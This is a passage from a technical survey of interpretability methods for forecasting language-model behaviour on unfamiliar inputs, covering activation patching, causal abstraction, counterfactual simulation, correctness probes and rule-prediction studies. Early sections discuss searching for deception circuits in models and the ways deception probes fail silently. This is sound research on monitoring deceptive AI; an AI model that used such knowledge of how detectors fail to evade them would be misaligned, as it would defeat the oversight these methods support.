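The patch has changed $q$ from 0 to −1, so the answer may switch from Mary to John, even though the model never uses this pathway for either sentence. This can happen because $v$ mixes two directions: one along which the sentences differ but which has no effect on the answer, and one which affects the answer but along which the sentences are the same. A researcher who saw the switch would wrongly conclude that $v$ carries the name. An automated search for a direction that changes the answer can find such a mixture without anyone intending it.

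In this example, replacing the whole activation exposes the mistake, because it turns $(1,0)$ into $(-1,0)$, leaves $q$ at zero and doesn't change the answer. A partial replacement that affects the answer much more than the full one is therefore suspicious, but it isn't proof of a mistake, because in a real network the rest of the activation might counteract a genuine effect. Researchers can also check whether the patched value, here $q=-1$, ever occurs on ordinary inputs.

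A successful intervention can mislead forecasters by seeming to identify what will determine the model's answers to new prompts. A forecast based on $v$ would depend partly on $p$, which never affects the answer. Even the results of a sound intervention may not hold on new data, because ablating a component can have different effects there than on familiar data.

### The proxy fidelity problem

The "proxy fidelity problem", as Barez and colleagues call it, is whether a simplified model has learned the original's mechanisms or only reproduces its behaviour. It matters most when researchers find no deception circuit in the simplified model, because the original may still have one.

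The refusal experiment is a mild real example. Qwen had a refusal direction, but someone who examined only the web-text dictionary would have found features for harm in general, newlines and chemistry, and could easily have concluded that the model had no distinct mechanism for refusing. The researchers knew what the dictionary was missing, but they would not know that in a search for deception.

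Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations. Suppose that a developer initially puts the chance of a deception circuit at 10%, that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the model, and that researchers would recognise it if their analysis covered it. After they find nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90}\approx 7.2\%$$

With 95% coverage it would fall to about 0.6%. But nobody knows how to measure coverage this way for a real model, and deception might well occur on inputs that the analysis covers poorly. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend stating what was searched, for example that no deception circuit appeared among the highest-scoring 10% of components and connections.

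One proposed remedy is to test whether the simplified model is a causal abstraction of the original, meaning that its intermediate steps correspond to steps in the network. Suppose researchers believe a network computes $a+b+c$ by first adding $a$ and $b$. They run it on $1+2+3$ and on $4+5+6$, then replace the activations thought to hold $1+2$ in the first run with those thought to hold $4+5$ in the second. If they are right, the first run should now output $9+3=12$. Researchers repeat this swap, called an interchange intervention, on many pairs of inputs to measure how often the simplified model predicts the effect correctly. They can also train the simplified model to do better on this test.

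A successful interchange intervention is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, because a network that computes the sum in another order would usually give the wrong answer after the swap. But the test covers only the steps researchers proposed and the inputs they tried. A network could pass the test on every ordinary sum and still contain a separate mechanism that activates when $a$ is 7,391. A swap along a poorly chosen direction may also succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

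Another remedy is to track what the simplification leaves out, as Ameisen and colleagues' local models do with their error terms. If much of the influence on an answer passes through these terms, the features do not explain the answer. But an error term doesn't show what is missing, and even a small one can matter. In the DeepMind experiment, the discarded part of the activations made almost no difference on familiar prompts but a noticeable difference on new jailbreaks.

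Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much two models' computations can differ when one reconstructs the other's activations to a given accuracy. Such a limit would be valuable, but finding one is still an open problem. Even a thorough analysis of a very small network can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small networks carry out operations on mathematical groups. A second team replaced it in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts had missed part of the mechanism.

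### Recognising each failure

These failures are usually hard to notice, because a probe that no longer tracks deception still produces a score for every input. Developers have to look for signs such as the following.

| Failure | Signs |
|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks a relevant feature | A probe on the reconstruction does worse than one on the raw activations, especially on new inputs |
| A feature is narrower than its description | It is inactive on translations or paraphrases of the examples it was named after |
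| A feature depends on one training run | A second dictionary, trained from different starting weights, has no close match |
| A circuit is specific to one format | Its output departs from the model's when researchers run it on another format |
| A probe detects an accompanying cue | Its AUC-ROC falls to 0.5 or below when the cue is absent or reversed |
| An intervention uses a dormant pathway | Replacing one direction has much more effect than replacing the whole activation, or produces values that ordinary inputs never do |
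| The simplified model lacks a mechanism | Error terms carry much of the effect, or the same intervention changes the two models differently |

Most of these checks need examples of the new kind of input, and testing a probe also requires knowing which examples are lies. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to measure performance after deployment and keeping other safeguards in place. When labels are scarce, a developer can at least compare the probe's scores on live data with its scores on the test set. A sudden change suggests that the inputs have shifted, although a probe can also fail while its scores look normal.

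## Predicting whether individual answers will be right

A probe fails when it has learned a cue that merely accompanied what it was supposed to detect. One way to avoid such cues is to base predictions on quantities the model uses to reach its answer. A Stanford team tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicting whether a model's answers to individual questions were correct.

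The team calls these quantities causal variables, meaning intermediate results that the model computes and that its answer depends on. Researchers can show this dependence by changing a variable and watching the answer change. The team assumes that a model that consistently answers one kind of question correctly must have a systematic way of doing so. If the model carries out the same steps on an unfamiliar question, its answer is probably right; otherwise, it deserves less trust.

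The assumption doesn't always hold. GPT-2's circuit for names kept working on prompts where the algorithm it was thought to use should have failed, so a model can be right without following the expected steps. A model that follows every step can also be wrong, for example because it has learned a false fact.

### Finding a causal variable

Researchers have to start with an account of how the model solves the task. The team took its accounts of all five tasks from existing research. One task is to say whether an item's price lies within a given range. According to this research, a model checks whether the price is above the lower bound and, separately, whether it is below the upper bound, and answers "yes" only if both checks succeed.

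The next step is to find where the model stores the result of each check. For this the team used distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues published in 2024. It relies on interchange interventions, the swaps of activations between two runs that researchers also use to test for causal abstraction. A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so the search learns a set of directions along which to copy. Let the rows of $Q$ be those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1. If $r_{\text{base}}$ holds the activations that receive the copy and $r_{\text{source}}$ those that supply it, the swap produces

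$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The first term keeps everything outside the chosen directions, and the second brings in the source's values along them.

The account of the task implies what the answer should be after each swap. Suppose the base question fails only the lower-bound check and the source question passes it. If the directions in $Q$ hold the result of that check, the swap should turn "no" into "yes". The search adjusts $Q$, but not the model, so that as many swaps as possible give the implied answer. The share of swaps that do is the interchange intervention accuracy.

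The team trained $Q$ on 10,000 pairs of questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly. They found the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

### Checking the variable on a new question

Suppose a user writes prices with lira signs, while all the questions used in the search had dollar signs. The user asks whether an item at 6.20 lira costs between 4.50 and 9.75 lira, and Llama answers "yes". A forecaster can use counterfactual simulation to find out whether Llama reached this answer in its usual way. This method tests whether the stored result of each check still works when copied into other questions.

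To test the lower-bound check, the forecaster takes a dollar question that fails only this check, such as whether an item at 3 dollars costs between 8 and 15 dollars. Llama correctly answers "no". The forecaster then reruns the question with the lower-bound result copied from the lira run. If Llama computed in the lira run that 6.20 is above 4.50, both checks now succeed and the answer should change to "yes". If the answer stays "no", the lira run probably didn't contain a usable lower-bound result, and Llama's "yes" to the lira question is suspect.

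A single swap could succeed or fail because of something peculiar to that dollar question, so the forecaster repeats it with others. In the notation of the Stanford paper, $V$ is the causal variable, $Y$ is the output and $B$ is the background, meaning everything in the activations apart from $V$. The quantity of interest is how strongly $V$ determines the output, averaged over backgrounds:

$$P(Y\mid V)=\mathbb{E}_{B}\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big]$$

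With $k$ background questions, the forecaster can estimate it by

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i=y_i^{*}\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the answer after swap $i$, $y_i^{*}$ is the answer that the account implies, and the bracket counts 1 when they match. If 14 of 16 swaps give the implied answer, the score is 0.875. The forecaster then does the same for the upper-bound check, using dollar questions that fail only that one.

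The forecaster doesn't need to know the right answer to the lira question. If Llama answers "yes", both checks should have succeeded, and the swaps test whether they did. A "no" is harder to interpret because either check could have failed. Llama also seems to skip the upper-bound check and answer "no" once the lower-bound check has failed.

### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation requires many runs of the model. If a reply to a price question is 98 tokens long and the forecaster uses 16 background questions, simulating one check takes 1,568 passes through the network, compared with 98 for generating the reply once.

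Value probing does not require the swaps. Once distributed alignment search has found the directions for a variable, researchers train a small classifier on them to read the variable's value, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. On a new question, the forecast is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value. A probability near 50% suggests that the model has not clearly determined whether the price is above the bound. The method takes only part of one forward pass, because the forecaster can stop at the layer that stores the variable.

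An ordinary correctness probe learns from examples of both right and wrong answers. Value probing and counterfactual simulation need only right answers, which is useful when a model rarely fails. However, the classifier used in value probing usually gives more confident predictions for activations further from its decision boundary. An activation unlike any in the training set can therefore get a high score even when the model has computed nothing meaningful.

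### Results on ten shifts

The team tested the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and two shifts per task. Besides judging price ranges, Llama had to pick out the name that occurs only once in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The shifts changed details that should not matter, such as spelling or wording, and the team chose shifts that lowered Llama's accuracy. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

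Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table gives one shift for each task and shows the best version of a method where the team tried several.

| Task and shift | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, with lira signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
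| Unrepeated name, with Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, with both examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer. The probe on the last prompt token, an ordinary correctness probe, was the least stable method on the name task. Its score was 0.822 on familiar prompts but fell to 0.444 when the team rephrased them, which is worse than guessing.

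Moving the same kind of probe to the location of the causal variable usually helped. Its AUC-ROC rose from 0.607 to 0.806 with Chinese names, and from 0.444 to 0.665 with rephrased name prompts. This comparison is good evidence for the team's idea because only the probe's location changed. But on the rephrased prompts, a probe on background activations did better, at 0.749, so signals outside the causal variable can also remain predictive when the prompts change.

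In the country task, confidence became a worse predictor of whether Llama was right as the shift got larger. Llama was given two example cities from one country and then had to name the country of a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, it was right 89% of the time, and the best version of confidence had an AUC-ROC of 0.933. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC for confidence fell to 0.739, a loss of nearly half its advantage over guessing. Counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested.

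The advantage can depend on knowing how to find the answer in the model's output. The version that scored 0.856 for lira signs looked for "yes" or "no" in Llama's reply. A version that used the probabilities of the reply's words, without picking out the answer, scored only 0.624, about the same as confidence.

### When the mechanism is barely known

MMLU covers 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law. Nobody can explain how Llama solves all these questions, so the team used the one step the questions share, in which the model picks an option by its position. Counterfactual simulation can therefore check whether Llama has settled on an option, but not whether it reasoned correctly about algebra.

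On ordinary MMLU questions it reached an AUC-ROC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. It did better than confidence when the team added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A". This may be an unusually favourable case, because the added text interferes with choosing an option, which is the step the simulation checks.

The need for a known mechanism limits the method more than the amount of computation does. Researchers understand how models do the price and name tasks because those tasks are short and artificial, but most of what users ask has no known mechanism. The team suggests that automated tools could propose mechanisms, and that tasks involving structured documents, such as medical records, may share enough steps for a partial explanation to be useful. Distributed alignment search also assumes that the model stores each variable linearly, which is only sometimes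 true.

The team also found variables in early layers that reliably changed the answer when swapped but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables whether or not it later makes a mistake. In the price task, for instance, a variable that only recorded the item's price would have a large effect on the answer, but Llama could copy the price correctly and then fail to compare it with the bounds.

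### Larger models and computer code

The Stanford team did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computing it would take. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the method to two more recent models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether each program was correct with a single "yes" or "no". The task was to predict whether that judgement was right. The models' judgements were mediocre, with accuracies of 57% to 74% when correct and incorrect programs are given equal weight.

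Campos and colleagues treated the model's internal assessment of the program as the causal variable and located it along six directions. They then trained forecasters on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another. For Qwen, value probing and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC-ROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. The swaps used in counterfactual simulation added nothing here, so value probing, which needs less compute, would be enough. Six randomly chosen directions gave only 0.48 to 0.61, which rules out the explanation that any small set of directions transfers well between languages.

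For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. The success rate of swaps was also a poor guide to which layer to use for prediction. In some later layers, swapping the variable changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probing predicted no better with the learned directions than with random ones. In two earlier layers, swaps succeeded only 54% to 64% of the time, but the learned directions did predict better than random ones.

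The methods transferred less well to a new kind of programming problem than to a new language. After training on algorithmic puzzles, all the methods that read Qwen's activations scored below 0.5 on practical tasks that use software libraries, while confidence scored 0.552. None of the methods transferred reliably in both directions. The Stanford results therefore carry over to code for one model and one kind of shift.

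### How hard it is to change an answer

A related method doesn't need an account of the task, so it also works for open-ended questions. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured how far they had to shift a model's activations before its answer changed. They used the J-lens to find the word that most of the last ten layers seemed ready to produce, then steered the activations towards or away from that word in increasingly large steps. An answer that changes after a small shift is more likely to be wrong.

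Across three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and five sets of questions, the size of the smallest effective push had an AUC-ROC of 0.56 to 0.75. This is a modest result for a method that can take 100 reruns per question. For Llama on trivia questions, the model's uncertainty about each word of its answer had an AUC-ROC of 0.834 by itself, and adding push size raised this only to 0.846. On medical questions, adding push size lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.753 to 0.736. Push size was more useful alongside self-consistency, which measures how often a model gives the same answer when it generates several. For Gemma on trivia, combining the two raised the AUC-ROC from 0.653 to 0.752.

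The measure did worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wrong answers there took a fairly hard push to change, so a wrong answer can still be firmly settled. Such errors are hard to predict with any method based on how settled an answer is.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about selected people and things. Llama's accuracy on questions about them rose from 11.1% to 55.4%, and its answers became harder to change. Qwen's answers to these questions also became harder to change, but its answers about subjects left out of the training did so by almost as much. So, at least for Qwen, an answer becoming harder to change after training is poor evidence that the model has learned the fact.

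### Long reasoning

Most current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes counterfactual simulation harder. Each added token increases the computation needed for the swaps, and the place where the model stores a variable shifts with the length of the text. For these reasons, Campos and colleagues had gpt-oss judge programs without reasoning first, although reasoning made its judgments more accurate.

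Researchers can examine each step of a model's reasoning instead of forecasting whether the final answer will be right. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and recorded which features influenced one another as the model wrote each step. They trained a classifier on properties of this network of influences, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. On arithmetic, the classifier detected wrong steps with an AUC-ROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best simpler method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, it reached 0.702, compared with 0.626.

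In one case, the classifier also led Zhao and colleagues to a cause of the error. Llama was calculating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the final 7. The researchers found that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active, and when they switched it off, Llama reached the correct answer.

The classifier did not carry over well to new kinds of problem. After training on arithmetic, its AUC-ROC on GSM8K was 0.570, below the simpler method. Training on all three of the study's tasks together restored it to 0.706, but that requires examples of each task. Even on the kind of problem it was trained on, the classifier would have to flag about 80% of the correct steps in GSM8K to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The researchers consider that it needs too much computing power for practical use and present it as a way to study errors.

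Predicting success before the reasoning starts takes much less computing, but it may become harder as the reasoning gets longer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from the end of the question. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned briefly about mathematics problems, a linear probe predicted its success with an AUC-ROC of 0.78. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC-ROC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at that setting, so some of the information was still there in a different form. But on another set of competition problems, the flexible probe did much worse than the linear one at the same setting.

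### Forecasts from the question or the output alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared a probe on the question's final token with two methods that don't use the model's internals: training a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text, and asking the model how confident it was. They trained the probe and the classifier on trivia and tested them on other subjects, using six models of up to 70 billion parameters.

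The text classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe usually did better on new subjects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe predicted whether the model would correctly name a city's country with an AUC-ROC of 0.880, compared with 0.672 for the text classifier and 0.694 for stated confidence. This result suggests that a general signal of whether a model knows a fact can carry over to new subjects, even though the probe had no account of any mechanism. The signal did not extend to reasoning on GSM8K, where the same probe scored 0.499 and none of the three methods did much better than chance for any model.

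Classifiers that see only the question sometimes predict success as well as probes do. On programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe for a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.81, while a classifier using word frequencies scored 0.83. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much each question relies on various abilities and predicts success from those ratings, including on new tasks. Developers can use such ratings without access to the model's weights.

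Another option is to wait for the first output token and predict from the activations there whether the answer will be right. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy with this method and finds that asking the model about its own correctness is of little use.

Comparing a model's internal states across several answers to the same question can fail to predict whether those answers are right. Campos and colleagues had Qwen write several programs for each problem and measured how similar its internal states were after writing them. On algorithmic puzzles, this similarity predicted success no better than chance (0.504), while the model's confidence scored 0.877.

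Campos and colleagues also found that many successful forecasts depend mainly on the question rather than the answer. When they predicted whether Qwen's programs were correct, a probe given only the problem did as well as one also given the program, with AUC-ROCs of 0.891 and 0.886. For gpt-oss, adding the program raised the AUC-ROC from 0.720 to 0.851. After a change of language, every method was weak at telling a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem, with AUC-ROCs of 0.58 to 0.64 for both models. Developers can use such forecasts to decide which problems need checking, but they are a poor way to choose among several answers to one problem.

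## Predicting which rule a model will follow

Forecasters who know the rule a model follows don't have to start again with every new question. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, released by a team at Harvard in 2025 and revised in 2026, tests whether a model's attention patterns on familiar data can reveal its rule when its answers on that data fit more than one.

### Two rules for the same brackets

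The team trained small transformers to accept or reject strings made of one type of bracket. The depth $d(j)$ is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first $j$ brackets of a string. The counting rule accepts a string of length $n$ if $d(n)=0$. The nesting rule also requires $d(j)\ge 0$ at every position, so no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

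| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | accept | accept | Training |
| `)(((` | reject | reject | Training |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | Test only |

In the last string, the depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The third bracket has nothing to close, so the depth becomes negative, which the team calls a violation. The two rules agree on every training string and disagree on all 1,000 test strings.

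The 270 models had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. For each of the 18 combinations, the team trained 15 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training strings. Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

Sixty-six models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected every one, as the nesting rule requires. Saying that a model follows the nesting rule is therefore usually an approximation, and a forecaster who applied the rule to one particular string could still be wrong. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data altered the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

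Eighteen models followed neither of the expected rules, counting and nesting, so a forecast of either would have been wrong. They accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. On familiar data this shortcut would mislabel half of the strings that a model should reject, yet these models were almost perfect there, so they must have used it only on unfamiliar strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. The team suspects that the shortcut is left over from early training, when many other one-layer models seem to pass through a similar phase, and that weight decay normally removes it.

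### Attention heads that track nesting

The Harvard team looked for a sign of nesting in the models' attention patterns and guessed that models with the sign would follow the nesting rule. Unlike Friedman and colleagues, they did not build a simplified model.

The models classify each string at its end marker, so the team recorded how much attention each head pays from that marker to every bracket. A head tracks violations on a string if a threshold on attention perfectly separates the violations from the other brackets. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

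Most hierarchical heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the brackets that are violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string's last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attends more to the brackets that are not violations. In `)(((`, only the first bracket is a violation, so a violation-detecting head attends more to that bracket and a sign-matching head attends more to the other three. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

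No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned to nest. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with at least one such head on familiar data rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway, and only 2% of them rejected fewer than a fifth of the test strings.

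A fairer test compares the heads, as predictors, with information that requires no interpretability. The team predicted which models would fall into the nesting group, first for randomly chosen models and then for models whose combination of depth and weight decay did not appear in the data used to fit the predictors. The AUC-ROCs are below.

| Information used | Random models | Unseen combination |
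|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings are available, a developer can skip the attention patterns, since the settings alone predict better which rule a model will follow. For an unseen combination of settings, the settings are almost useless, but the attention patterns still help. This test is also harder because all the models in it have the same depth, so the predictor can't improve its score by recognising one-layer models.

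The general statistics, which include the largest share of attention on any token and the share on the last tenth of the string, did slightly better than the heads, although they involve no notion of nesting. Attention on familiar data clearly contains information about the rule that a forecaster can extract without the team's interpretation. But the interpretation lets researchers make a prediction before seeing how any model behaves on test strings, whereas the statistics became useful only after the team had fitted a classifier to models whose behaviour they already knew.

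### The same test with English questions

The team repeated the test on 79 language models that turn statements into questions. A model should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These two auxiliaries were always the same word in the training sentences. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

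These models had six layers and about 19 million parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest bracket models. They shared one design and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and data order, so their settings couldn't explain the differences in their behaviour. The team looked for attention heads in the first three layers that, just before the model wrote the question, put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

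Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and 85% of the models that did so had the head. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting each model's rule from whether it had the head would be right for about 57 of the 79 models, compared with about 53 for predicting the main-clause rule every time. The head's AUC-ROC was 0.76.

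This head's role is also less clear than in the bracket task. The main auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head that attends to it there may just be attending to the first auxiliary. The neuron that might respond to doctors or to men is ambiguous in the same way. The correlation is real, but the head's behaviour on familiar sentences doesn't explain why the head should predict the main-clause rule.

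### Removing the heads

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model follow the rule less. The Harvard team tested this by making every head in a bracket model spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens, which removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the model intact. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the test strings, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. So although having a sign-matching head predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, removing that head's attention pattern makes the model follow the rule more. Disabling heads one at a time, or replacing their attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

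This contrast appears when the team classifies heads by their behaviour on the test strings. A forecaster can classify them only by their behaviour on familiar strings, and the contrast then largely disappears because ablation tends to reduce nesting for both types. The classifications differ because some heads behave differently on the test strings. A test string always ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head should favour the brackets that are not violations, but 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings. Overall, 23% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings no longer met the definition on the test strings.

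Ablation on familiar strings did little to predict these results. It lowered accuracy there by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and test strings were weakly correlated (0.24, where 1 is a perfect match). The team suggests that models have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. Even if disabling a component changes nothing on familiar inputs, the model could therefore still depend heavily on it for new ones.

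In the question models, disabling the heads had an average effect of less than one percentage point on new sentences, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The team therefore presents the sign-matching result as proof that a predictive sign can work against the behaviour it predicts, but doesn't claim that this is common.

### Does a useful sign have to be a cause?

Stanford's *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* found that the most robust features for predicting whether individual answers are correct were those with a distinctive causal role. This is presumably because a feature that merely correlates with a behaviour can stop doing so when the data change.

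The Harvard team holds that a reliable trace is enough for prediction. They call this position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts observations, whether or not the things it describes are real. Much observational science relies on signs that are not causes. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle would not prevent one.

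The sign-matching heads show that an indicator can predict a behaviour without supporting it. Conversely, the Stanford team found that some variables in early layers had a causal role but didn't predict well. The team's counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new question, whereas the Harvard forecasts use only familiar data and cover strings the model has never processed. Making that kind of forecast from causes would require identifying the causes on familiar data, where the Harvard team's ablations were a poor guide.

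One causal measure does come with a guarantee based on training data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, swap activations between runs to measure how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. They prove that if this index is at least $M_0$ on the training data, moving to new combinations of familiar parts adds an error of at most

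$$O(1-M_0)$$

beyond the ordinary gap between training and test performance and some statistical terms. The guarantee concerns the size of the error and does not identify the rule behind it. The notation also leaves out a constant factor, so the formula alone gives no error rate for a particular model.

The correlation between a trace and a behaviour can fail when conditions change. A barometer's reading falls when someone carries it up a mountain, even if no storm is coming. To expect this, a person has to know that the barometer measures air pressure, not just that its reading falls before storms. So it matters why a trace accompanies a behaviour, even if the trace doesn't cause it. The Harvard team has no firm explanation for the sign-matching heads. Weight decay makes these heads more common, so they are probably not left over from early training. The team conjectures that they are either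 a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. Each task also had only one kind of unfamiliar input, so the study doesn't show whether the traces would still predict behaviour on other kinds.

### Signs in the weights

The two valleys among the 100 copies of BERT are an earlier case of a sign that predicted a rule across many models. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found them by mixing the weights of two trained copies, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

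$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

If the loss $L$ of the mixture rises above the weighted average of the two copies' own losses, a ridge lies between them. Its height is

$$\max_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big]$$

The researchers defined the distance between two copies of the model as the largest loss barrier on any segment of the straight line between their weights, and grouped the copies by this distance. Measuring it requires only data like the training data, and the training set itself is enough.

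The 12 copies in the smaller group averaged 9.6% accuracy on the HANS sentence pairs that expose word matching, compared with 30.1% in the larger group. On familiar pairs, the averages were 83.9% and 84.4%. That half-point difference is small but 2.5 times the typical spread within a group, so someone comparing a hundred copies would have found a hint of the grouping in the familiar scores as well. The groups also began to form before training ended. In a related task about duplicate questions, copies near the middle of a group became more firmly settled in it as training went on, which suggests that developers could sometimes predict the final rule early.

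Juneja and colleagues found that copies in the larger group were more sensitive to syntax and tended to pick up a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence entails any complete phrase it contains. Copies in the smaller group tended to do better on the part of HANS that exposes this shortcut. Someone who expected the larger group to do better there, based on its results on the word-matching test, would have been wrong. Knowing the rule would have prevented this mistake, because a model that ignores word order cannot identify phrases and so cannot use the phrase shortcut.

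The sign also failed to carry over to RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer with slightly different methods. Copies of RoBERTa did better on the word-matching test and showed no clear groups, although the ridges between them were about as high as those between copies of BERT. Even with BERT, the groups largely disappeared when the researchers trained the output layer alone before the rest of the network. In either case, a developer would have had no clear groups to use in predicting which rule a copy would follow.

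### Ranking image classifiers

Recent work on image classifiers predicts how accurate each model will be on unfamiliar pictures without identifying its rule. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers might predict such performance from invariance, meaning that a model treats an input in the same way after a change that shouldn't matter. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, look for invariance in circuits. They extract a circuit for each class of object, such as dogs, in two styles of picture. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and class $j$ in the other, the score for a model with $c$ classes is

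$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}$$

The score is high when the dog circuit stays the same from photographs to sketches and differs from the circuits for other objects. If the average similarity is 0.8 between circuits for the same class and 0.3 between circuits for different classes, the score is 0.5.

The researchers ranked 48 models by this score on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They compared this ranking with the models' ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training, and the correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Three measures that compare activations reached 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. Banerjee and colleagues argue that such measures miss rerouting, in which two networks produce the same activations through different connections.

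They also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, assuming that more accurate models have higher average scores. A forecaster mostly needs to know whether this assumption holds, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments. The models tested spanned four architectures and four training objectives, so the result doesn't show that the score could distinguish near-identical models such as the copies of BERT.

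*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two circuit-based measures to study vision transformers. The measure for choosing a model before deployment compares how much the model relies on its deep layers and on its shallow layers. On average, it correlated with accuracy on new data 13.4% better than existing measures did.

However, accuracy on familiar pictures is also a strong predictor. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives results for 12 pairs of training and test styles in PACS. On average, the circuit measure accounts for about 86% of the variation in accuracy on the new style, and familiar accuracy for about 77%. For ranking the models, which is what matters when choosing one, the correlations average 0.90 for the circuit measure and 0.88 for familiar accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues also report 0.88 for their score, though their models were different. The circuit measure had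 a clearer advantage on wildlife photographs from new locations, with an average of 0.84 compared with 0.71 for familiar accuracy.

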